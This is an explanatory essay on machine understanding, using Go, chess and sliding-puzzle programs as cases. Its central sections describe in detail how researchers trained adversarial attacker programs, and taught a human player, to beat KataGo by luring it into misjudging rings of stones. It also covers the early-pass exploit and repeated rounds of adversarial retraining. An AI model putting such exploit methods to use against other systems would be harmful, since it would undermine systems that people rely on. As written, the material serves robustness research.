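# Understanding and pattern-matching in machines: what uneven competence shows

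## What it means to ask whether a machine understands a game

Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers debate whether a computer system that performs a task well also understands what it is dealing with, and what evidence could settle the question. Board games are convenient test cases because their rules are exact and their results are easy to score.

Computer programs play the board game Go better than any human champion, yet in a few kinds of position strong programs have lost large groups of stones that a beginner would have saved. Some people conclude that the programs never understood Go. Others reply that anything able to beat every professional must understand the game, even if its understanding has a gap. The two sides can agree about every move of every game and still disagree, because "understands the game" has several meanings.

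### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and an empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, a lone stone in a corner has two, and two stones side by side in the middle share six. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

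Most versions of the rules also forbid a player to place a stone that would leave its own group without liberties, unless the move captures something. The idea of two eyes follows from this rule. If a white group encloses a single empty point, called an eye, Black can fill the outside liberties and then play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group encloses two separate points, Black cannot play in either one, because the black stone would have no liberties and White would still have the other point as a liberty. Unless White fills an eye, the group is safe for the rest of the game, and players call it alive.

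A group without two eyes may still survive by capturing the stones around it. Often two such groups are in contact, and each side races to fill the other's liberties. The side that starts with fewer liberties usually loses. Counting them is tedious, but a beginner can do it.

### Senses of "understand"

Someone who says that a player understands Go may mean only that the player knows these rules. A short program can know them in that sense, since it can reject every illegal move and score every finished game correctly. The speaker may instead mean that the player plays well, which results can show. A more demanding meaning is that the player grasps why good moves are good. For example, a move may be good because it gives a white group its second eye. A player who grasps this can also tell that the move would be a waste if the group already had two eyes, and that Black would like to play there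 first. Sometimes the speaker means that the player can explain all this to someone else.

People can have some of these accomplishments without the others. Some strong players say only that a move felt right, and some good commentators explain games that they could never have played. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding includes the ability to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to an ability to articulate reasons. A person who sorts chicks by sex may know that a chick is male without being able to say how they know. It sounds much stranger to claim that somebody understands the American Civil War but cannot describe how any part of it relates to any other. Stephen Grimm, however, holds that a person can understand something without being able to put that understanding into words.

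If understanding a game required explaining one's moves, a Go program that outputs only moves and winning chances would not qualify, however well it played. Neither would a strong human player who cannot put a move into words. That seems a good reason to treat explanation as evidence of understanding rather than as a condition of it.

Philosophers also sort understanding by what a person understands. A person can understand an expression or a concept, such as "liberty", why something is so, such as why a particular white group died, or a whole subject matter. Philosophers call the third kind objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* explains that it appears in sentences of the form "I understand X", where X is a body of information. Jonathan Kvanvig's examples include politics and the presidency, and Go also fits. A newcomer can understand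 why one group died, after a friend has shown the sequence, and still understand very little of Go. Similarly, if a program loses a group it should have saved, saying that it lacks the concept of a liberty is different from saying that it does not understand Go, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other.

Much of the literature that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys starts from the idea that a person who understands a subject not only has true beliefs about it but also sees how things depend on one another. Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld add that understanding gives a person abilities that others lack. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Alison Hills describes someone who accepts on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we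 owe help to the needy, but who has only a dim idea of how that reason supports the conclusion. A Go pupil may likewise repeat a teacher's statement that a group lives because it has two eyes, without knowing whether the next group lives. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa, by contrast, hold that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities like the mechanic's, so understanding needs no extra mental power.

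From here on, understanding will mean grasping how the parts of a subject hang together well enough to handle new cases. That wording leaves open what the grasping consists in, and on this point accounts of machine understanding divide. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, bring out the division with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula,

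d = ½ × g × t²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION scores only 76% on the same test. Which program has the better understanding of falling objects?

On what Chen and colleagues call an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance, so LOOK-UP seems to understand better than EQUATION. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how distance depends on time, which only EQUATION has. A defender of the ability-based account need not conclude that LOOK-UP understands better, though, because EQUATION produces a decent answer for a time that is missing from the table, while LOOK-UP fails. The two accounts can therefore agree about this pair if the test reaches far enough beyond the stored cases. They still disagree about whether a wide enough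 range of successes is itself understanding, as the ability-based account holds, or only evidence of something inside the system, as the model-based account holds. Some philosophers add further conditions, such as the right causal history or conscious experience, which neither falling-object program was designed to meet.

No Go program could work by look-up alone. Go has around 10^170 legal positions, far too many to store, and a game between strong players soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. A program that wins regularly must therefore generalise somehow.

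Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a more detailed version of the model-based idea, with three levels. Conceptual understanding requires an internal representation that unites the many appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding links such representations into particular facts and tracks how those facts change. Principled understanding replaces separately memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them. The levels were meant for language models, but they apply fairly easily to Go. The first would be having a representation of liberties, the second registering that a particular group now has three, and the third computing in general who wins a race to capture. A program might reach the second level for most groups on most boards without ever reaching the third.

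### How the programs work

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For Go, the input is the position, coded as numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. The network finally produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

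The weights start random. In training, the computer runs the network on a position, compares its output with a target and computes the size of the error, called the loss. It then uses calculus to find whether a small increase or a small decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over many positions. Nobody needs to write in a rule about eyes or liberties. If the finished network contains anything that corresponds to a liberty, it arose because it helped to lower the loss.

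In self-play, the program produces its own training targets by playing against itself. The result of each game becomes the target for the network's estimate of which side was winning in each position. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go this way, also used search to improve on the moves its network first suggested, then trained the network to suggest the moves the search ranked highest. The better network played the next round of games.

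The program looks ahead by searching. It tries a candidate move, then a reply, then a reply to that, and runs the network on the position it reaches. It returns most often to the lines that look promising, and after a set number of visits (positions examined) it usually plays the move it has explored most. More visits generally make the program stronger. But the network guides the search, so a line the network rates as hopeless may get few or no visits, even when it contains the move that saves the game.

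It therefore matters which system a claim about understanding refers to. Chen and colleagues recommend spelling out both the system and the target in the question "Does S understand T?" A bare network that plays its first choice and the same network searching with thousands of visits are different systems, and one may handle a position that defeats the other. The target must also be specified, because a program could understand openings better than capturing races.

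A system's training distribution is the range of cases it learns from, together with how often each kind occurs. A case is out of distribution if its kind is absent, or nearly absent, from training. A new case need not be out of distribution. Almost every middle-game position is new, but most resemble thousands that came up in training. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between success on unseen cases from the same distribution and success on cases outside it. When a program trains by playing against itself, the training games contain the positions that its copies steer towards, so a strange plan that neither copy ever tries is almost absent from training, however simple it may look to a human.

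A language model is also a neural network, but it works on text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers then adjust those numbers based on the surrounding text, so that "bat" loses its associations with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In basic training, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

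That is only the first stage for the systems people use. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers then train the model on examples of instructions and on human preferences, which alters the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. Developers also train some models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The finished product may have tools attached too. If one of those tools were a Go program, the product would play very well, and whether "it" understood Go would depend on whether the tool counted as part of it.

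The two kinds of machine have nearly opposite weaknesses. The Go program finds excellent moves but produces no commentary on them. A language model can produce fluent commentary on a game, but this does not show that it could have found the moves.

### Why researchers disagree

Most of the recent argument has been about language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" over whether these models understand what they read and write. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) described the two sides early on in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. One side relied on the models' performance in conversation and on comprehension tests. The other held that training on text teaches the form of language without its meaning, because the models have no experience or mental model of the world. Mitchell and Krakauer also raised a third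 possibility, that prediction on a vast scale might amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, and gave AlphaZero's chess as one of their examples.

This disagreement is partly about the word "understanding", as with the two falling-object programs, and partly about facts. Beckmann and Queloz stress that knowing what a network was trained to do reveals little about how it does it. "It only predicts the next token" and "it only learned to win" describe the training, and each is compatible with many internal mechanisms.

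In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of all those who qualified. Of these, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense, and 67% agreed when the model also had access to images or similar data. Agreement with the text-only statement was 61% among respondents in the United States and 31% among those in Europe. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure a model's understanding, so a fair number apparently believed that a model might gain understanding from text that such tests could not measure. Michael and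 colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use their own definition. Few objected that the question was ill-posed.

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, from a wider mix of fields. Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, but when asked to tick what those systems lacked, only 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues see a change since the even split of 2022. The comparison is shaky, because the earlier survey was about what some model could do in principle and the later one was about what existing systems lacked. The other 64% also did not necessarily believe that the systems understood language, since 47% left embodiment unticked on the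 same list even though a chatbot has no body.

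## Programs that play strongly and fail in particular positions

KataGo is an open-source Go program, first released in 2019, that many enthusiasts and professionals play against and use to analyse their games. It learns and chooses its moves much as AlphaZero does. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, another program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) studied a later, much stronger version in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They estimate that searching with 128 visits per move is enough to make it stronger than the best human players. Without search, their estimates of its strength range from the level of a top-100 European player to that of a top professional.

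They also found a way to beat KataGo almost every time. KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a large ring, and loses them when a simple move would save them. This is a local failure, a systematic failure on a narrow class of cases by a system that is strong elsewhere in the same task. A rating does not show such failures, because it averages over all of a player's games. Finding them requires a competence profile, a record of how well the system does on each kind of case.

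Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a second program, the attacker, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

The trap has three layers. A small group of the attacker's stones sits in the middle. A connected ring of KataGo's stones surrounds it, and more of the attacker's stones surround the ring, cutting it off from the rest of the board. If the ring does not have two eyes and cannot break out, its survival depends on a race to capture, and therefore on counting.

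Wang and colleagues analyse a game that shows how this happens. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker, playing White, opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board, which was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the centre to Black. From move 74 it began building a loose net around Black's stones in the top left, and over the next hundred moves those stones formed a ring around the "dead" group. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring.

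In most of its defeats, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the attacker captures the ring of stones. If KataGo had seen the danger and taken a calculated risk, its estimate would have been lower, so the high estimate suggests that it misjudged the position.

KataGo's occasional wins are less reassuring than they look. The Go expert reviewed ten of them. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke through the net, but with moves that a player far ahead might have made anyway to tidy up the board.

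### More search helps, but not enough

The attacker's win rate falls as KataGo searches more:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough, since 50 games leave a wide margin of error. But KataGo still lost most of its games when it used ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

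The first two rows come from a version of KataGo with a patch that Wang and colleagues had added because of a different weakness. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by inducing it to pass. The attacker then passed too, ending the game, and KataGo lost on points. This happened in 247 of a sample of 250 games. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by about 86. The computer rules in use count stones that human players would agree to remove as dead, so the failure depends partly on a scoring convention. It also disappeared once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. The patch, a hard-coded ban on early passing, eliminated it. Without the patch, KataGo did no better against the ring attack, and at 4,096 visits it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games.

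Search often fails to save the ring because, when the network rates it as safe, the search spends few visits on the moves that defend it. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, went back to its last chance to win in each, and let it search longer. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten. They then gave it a billion visits in five such positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five. The attacker seems to have learned to set deeper traps for opponents that search more. The last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of 25 wins over versions that searched less, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 wins over KataGo at ten million visits.

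### A weak player that beats a strong one

The attacker is bad at Go. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, though it was at some disadvantage there because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Players therefore can't all be ranked on a single scale where the higher-ranked player always wins, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

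People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same public server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it three, five and finally nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine handicap stones would have practically no chance of losing to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

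Pelrine learned a plan that he could describe in a few steps and carry out in games that all ran differently. The attack therefore did not rely on a freakish arrangement of stones, comparable to the few carefully computed dots that someone can alter in a picture to make an image-recognition system fail.

Other Go programs also have this weakness. The attacker, trained only against KataGo, still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a beginner would win no games against either program. Other players have used the attack by hand against several more programs.

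### Why the ring matters

David Wu, who created KataGo, argued in an online discussion in 2023 that the ring itself causes the error. When he edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the ring no longer closed but the group inside it stayed surrounded, the error disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for the same effect. They made pairs of positions that differed by one stone or two neighbouring stones, so that the ring was closed in one position and open in the other. They chose the stones so that the groups' liberties and the best move stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. Each main layer of the network outputs 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every point of the board. At layer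 26, out of about 40, a few channels had different values across the entire board depending on whether the ring was closed. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. When the ring was already open in both positions, moving a stone had no such effect.

That is decent evidence that something in the network responds to rings, but weaker evidence about where the mistake arises. When Wang and colleagues compared this network with a version retrained on ring positions, the two began to diverge several layers before layer 26, which may only be where an earlier error becomes most visible. They suggest altering those channels, which would test whether the channels cause the misjudgement or merely accompany it.

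### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu also proposed a mechanism. KataGo's network is convolutional, and in an ordinary convolutional layer the value at each point depends only on the values at that point and its immediate neighbours in the previous layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, because information about a liberty at the far end of a group has to travel from neighbour to neighbour, one step per layer, and training has to shape each step separately.

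A simple way to count liberties under these conditions is for each stone to pass a running total along the group in each direction. Suppose a stone in the middle of a row has one liberty of its own, to the north, and receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour and 1 from its western neighbour. It passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east, and can calculate the total for the whole row as 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The method also works on a group with branches, because only one route connects any two stones, so each liberty is counted once.

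In a ring two routes connect any two stones. A count that leaves a stone towards the west eventually comes back to it from the east, with that stone's own liberty already included, and the stone adds it again. If the ring has L liberties and a count goes round k times, the count reaches

k × L.

If a network counted a ring's liberties again on each circuit, a ring with 6 liberties would appear to have 12 after two circuits and 18 after three. A group with 18 liberties would win nearly any race to capture, so the network would rate the ring as safe.

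To get rings right, the network would have to record where each count came from or which stones it had already passed. That is harder to learn, and training will favour it only if it improves the network's results enough. Wu guesses that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape at once. The simple method would therefore give the right answer in almost every game. Wu has also described this as a choice between two definitions of a liberty count that agree on almost every group that occurs in play.

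Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that the main cause is the way a convolutional network passes information, combined with the shortage of examples. He allowed that the details might be wrong.

Two facts about KataGo complicate the details. According to Wang and colleagues, hand-written code already gives its network liberty counts as input. If double-counting occurs, it must therefore affect something the code does not supply, perhaps the number of moves an opponent would need to capture the group. That number can exceed the number of liberties because some liberties cannot be filled without preparation. The network also has components that combine information from the whole board in a single layer, so not everything has to travel point by point. But a summary of the whole board does not show which liberties belong to which group, so the network would still need another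 way to work that out.

Rings also make eyes harder to judge. A false eye is one that its owner will eventually have to fill. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes the usual rule of thumb, which is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a shape that players call the two-headed dragon, in which a group forms a loop with two eyes that are both false by this rule. The group lives because the stones around each eye connect through the rest of the loop, so the owner never has to fill either eye. Wu says that people also get this wrong at first, although most pick it up quickly after an explanation.

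### What retraining changed

If rings are too rare in training, adding more should help. In December 2022 Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The original attacker had won all 50 of its games, at 200 visits, against a network from just before the change. By May 2023 the newest network of the same design, playing without search, lost to that attacker in 5.9% of 2,000 games. With 32 visits, the new network won all 50 games.

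Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the improved program. The attacker recovered, winning 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring, but in the sample game they published, the ring lay along one side of the board instead of in a corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on rings. The attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against a network from May 2024, using a larger, more oblong ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones and be unable to recapture,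 because recapturing would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

They also tried a more systematic defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo could usually beat every attacker it had already met. The last attacker still won 42% of its games against the last version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. They trained a separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into its opponent. It won 81% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo had 4,096.

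Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender, because the same precaution works against all of them. In Tseng and colleagues' results, the program seems to have learned one family of rings at a time, with limited carry-over to the next, since a program that had learned what the rings have in common should have coped with the new ones. Still, attacks on the retrained networks won less often or stopped working against deep search, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take more resources than is practical.

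In the Go Magic interview, which looks back on this research, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still calls the problem unsolved. A capturing race can involve three or four groups, eyes of various sizes, shared liberties, and liberties that need preparation, and any of these can occur together with a ring. Added examples cover most of the combinations, but he expects the network to keep failing in some of the rest.

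### A network without convolution

Part of Wu's explanation is that the network is convolutional, and Tseng and colleagues tested that part by replacing it with a vision transformer, a relative of the networks behind language models. A transformer can combine information from any parts of the board within a single layer, without passing it from neighbour to neighbour. They trained this program from scratch by self-play, without any games from earlier Go programs. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but they estimate that it reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

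The transformer still failed on rings. An attacker given some further training beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues' original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. Pelrine could also beat it by hand.

So a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network. Wu had said in the earlier discussion that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The other half of his explanation, that large rings are rare in self-play, fits this result, because they are as rare for the transformer as for the convolutional network. The double-counting idea could also fit in a looser form. A transformer can gather liberties from all over the board at once, but training might still lead it to add up partial counts layer by layer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays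 only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that its games never test. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the problem.

### Ladders and other long sequences

Rarity cannot explain every local failure of Go programs, because some involve very common patterns. The best known of these patterns is the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. The attacker threatens to capture a stone by leaving it a single liberty. The defender extends it to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes one away again from the other side. This exchange repeats diagonally across the board, forming a staircase. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures all the stones in it. If it first reaches another of the defender's stones, the chased stones escape, and the attacker is usually left with a ruined position.

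Neither player has any real choice during the chase, so a person can trace the diagonal and see where it ends. Ladders are harder for a program because the outcome may be dozens of moves away and depend on one stone in the opposite corner. AlphaGo Zero, the immediate predecessor of AlphaZero, learned ladders only late in its training. Wang and colleagues report that many programs still misjudge them even with thousands of visits per move.

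KataGo no longer has this problem with ladders, because Wu added hand-written code that works them out and passes the answer to the network. Leela Zero has no such code. Its network learned to detect stones that would let the fleeing side escape, and this ability depends far more on one channel, very early in the network, than on anything else.

Wang and colleagues also built an artificial position that KataGo handles badly. Black has a row of separate groups, with two empty points between each group and the next. Whenever White plays on one of the two points, Black must take the other, and if White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any pair. By following this rule, Black connects all the groups and captures a large white group. A person sees the rule at once and only needs patience to follow it. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues conjecture that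 KataGo struggles because the plan, though simple, is long and a single mistake ruins it. Chess programs have similar trouble with fortresses, in which the weaker side moves its pieces back and forth behind a defence that the stronger side cannot break.

### A puzzle program that fails on easy boards

Nobody can say exactly how often each kind of ring came up in KataGo's training. The effect of rarity is easier to see when one person has chosen all the training data. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes such a case. It is an unreviewed demonstration on the author's own website and concerns one small model.

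The 15-puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four frame, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. An ordinary algorithm, the "teacher", solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a line of text. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next token in these lines, so predicting the text meant choosing the next move.

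He tested the model on 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them it played exactly the moves the teacher would have played. It solved two more by a different route and failed on the last two. Memory cannot account for this, since the puzzle has

16! / 2 = 10,461,394,944,000

solvable arrangements, and a million is about a hundred-thousandth of one per cent of them.

Next he gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. On a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the full stop, it also made a few moves and then failed. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for competence that is very high on some tasks and very low on others that people find easier.

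Easy boards are rare in training because the boards are scrambled at random and very few arrangements are close to the solution. Bhatia puts the chance that a random board is 20 moves or fewer from solved at about one in three million, so a million training boards would probably contain none. The chance that the solved board was among them is about one in ten million. People, by contrast, usually learn to solve nearly finished boards first.

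The model's training data did include nearly finished boards, because every solution passed through a board one move from solved just before it ended. The model also played the correct last move from such a board in each of the 2,998 test puzzles it solved. But it always reached that board after a long series of moves, in a line of text that began with a scrambled board, and never had to start from it. A person who can make the last move at the end of a long solution can also make it when the puzzle starts there. The model's skill at the last move was tied to the kind of text it had learned it from.

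## Does a blunder show a lack of understanding?

Long before KataGo lost its rings of stones, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used a chess program's blunder to argue, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that computers understand nothing at all. The program, Deep Thought, was a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue and had already beaten grandmasters.

### The capture that opened the wall

A chess pawn moves straight ahead but captures diagonally, so two opposing pawns that meet head-on block each other. In Penrose's position, blocked pawns form a wall across the board. Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, which would normally be enough to win, but these pieces cannot get past the wall. White can therefore draw by moving the king around behind it.

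Deep Thought, playing White, used a pawn to take one of the black rooks. The capture moved the pawn out of the wall and left White's position hopeless. Hartston (1996), in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, explains why most computers of the time went wrong in positions like this. They rated being one rook behind as better than being two behind, and Black needs some time to organise the winning breakthrough.

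Penrose thought that Deep Thought could only calculate one move after another, and had no idea what a wall of pawns achieves. As far as chess is concerned, his argument comes down to this:

1. Anyone who understands chess sees that White must not take the rook.
2. Deep Thought did not see it.
3. Therefore, Deep Thought did not understand chess.

Penrose combined examples like this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem to conclude that people can see things that no computation could discover, as Plus' review *Shadows of the Mind* (2001) explains. Under the theorem, any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The reviewer replies that nothing seems to prevent a machine from representing a problem in several ways, or from picking out patterns larger than a single move. In *On being 'dead-alive'*, the Times Higher Education reviewer objects that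 Deep Thought was a poor model of how a computer might simulate a mind. Both reviewers accept that Deep Thought lacked the idea of a pawn barrier, but deny that every other program must lack it.

### The 2017 puzzle and later engines

In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published another blocked position. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's queen and rooks are walled in. The bishops are free, but all three move on dark squares and White's pawns all stand on light ones. White draws by keeping the king on light squares and not capturing the black rooks.

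Chess programs, usually called engines, express their judgement of a position in pawns, so a score of 3 means an advantage worth three pawns. On the Institute's puzzle their scores were far off. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5 put Black 24.91 ahead. Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 ahead after five minutes, according to Doggers (2017), in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*

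But an engine can score a position wrongly and still play it correctly. ChessBase expected engines to hold the draw easily as White. Penrose later agreed that programs such as Fritz and Stockfish played correctly and drew, in remarks reproduced in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), but he still denied that they understood the position. Some programs on low skill settings did blunder. They avoided repeating moves for a draw, lost their bishops one after another and finally let a white pawn become a queen.

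The 2017 puzzle is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than the 1994 one, because Deep Thought chose a losing move, while the later engines chose good moves and misjudged the likely result. The rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves, and an engine that plays White correctly until then has arguably missed only the explanation for what it is doing.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested engines on 53 positions of this type, including two by Penrose, variations on them and other fortresses. An engine had to estimate the result, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. It passed if its estimate after searching was within 0.25 of the right answer. The researchers also used 560 difficult puzzles from the chess site Lichess, most of which do not involve blocked positions.

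The researchers were mainly interested in a team of ten AlphaZero players. A single network plays as all ten, and an extra input selects which one. Training rewards nine of them for placing their pieces differently from the others, since players with different habits might have different blind spots.

| Program | Penrose-type positions | Lichess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.2% | 99.7% |
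| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% | 99.9% |
| Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code to detect fortresses | 58.5% | 99.9% |
| AlphaZero | 45.3% | 93.7% |
| AlphaZero team, if any player is right | 54.7% | 98.6% |

The engines had 20 minutes per move, and each AlphaZero player ran 100 million simulations per position. Lichess had used Stockfish to check its solutions, which partly explains the near-perfect scores in the right-hand column, but the contrast between the columns is still large. Stockfish improved a good deal on the blocked positions over five years, but it still failed on more than 40% of them.

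The team's result looks better than it is because it counts a position as solved if any of the ten players solved it. When the program had to pick one player's answer without knowing the solution, it scored 49.7%, about the same as the team member trained without the reward for being different.

Zahavy and colleagues then let a smaller version of AlphaZero practise. Half of its self-play games started from puzzle positions, without the solutions, and afterwards it got 96% of the Penrose-type positions right. (They give its score before practice as 3.6% in one place and 40.9% in another, for what looks like the same set-up, so the size of the gain is unclear.) They also had it practise on 36 positions and tested it on the other 17. It got 15 right when the 17 were chosen at random, but only 2 when they were the 2017 position and all its variations. Their explanation is that AlphaZero generalises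 poorly to unfamiliar positions and explores too little, and they see no sign that the positions are beyond computation.

A more recent network does better on at least one fortress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, built a fortress in a lost position and drew with Stockfish. Without any search, the paper's largest network gives the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and puts the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and rated its own advantage at 7 pawns, and its rating stayed above 3 for over 100 moves. A rating of 3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

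Monroe and Chalmers picked this example, so it does not show how often their network recognises a fortress. It does count against the idea that a computer can judge a fortress only by calculating move after move. Penrose could reply that the network still has no genuine understanding, because he held that understanding requires awareness. But then his conclusion would not depend on the blunder, since he would also deny that a program that made no blunders understands chess.

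### Strong players miss simple moves too

In a 2006 game against the program Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, overlooked that it could checkmate him on its next move. Nobody concluded that he didn't understand chess, or even checkmate. Understanding chess therefore can't require seeing every simple point.

One such lapse might be a fluke, but Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet deliberately produced similar failures in strong players in experiments published in 2008. They were studying the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps a person from finding a better one. In their main chess problem, players had to find the shortest win in a position with two solutions. One was the "smothered mate", in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Experienced players know it well, and here it took five moves. The other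 was less familiar but took only three.

For comparison, they used an almost identical position in which the smothered mate no longer worked but the three-move mate still did. Players did much better on it. When the familiar solution was available, experts performed about as well as players rated three standard deviations (roughly 600 chess rating points) below them. The strongest players were the least affected.

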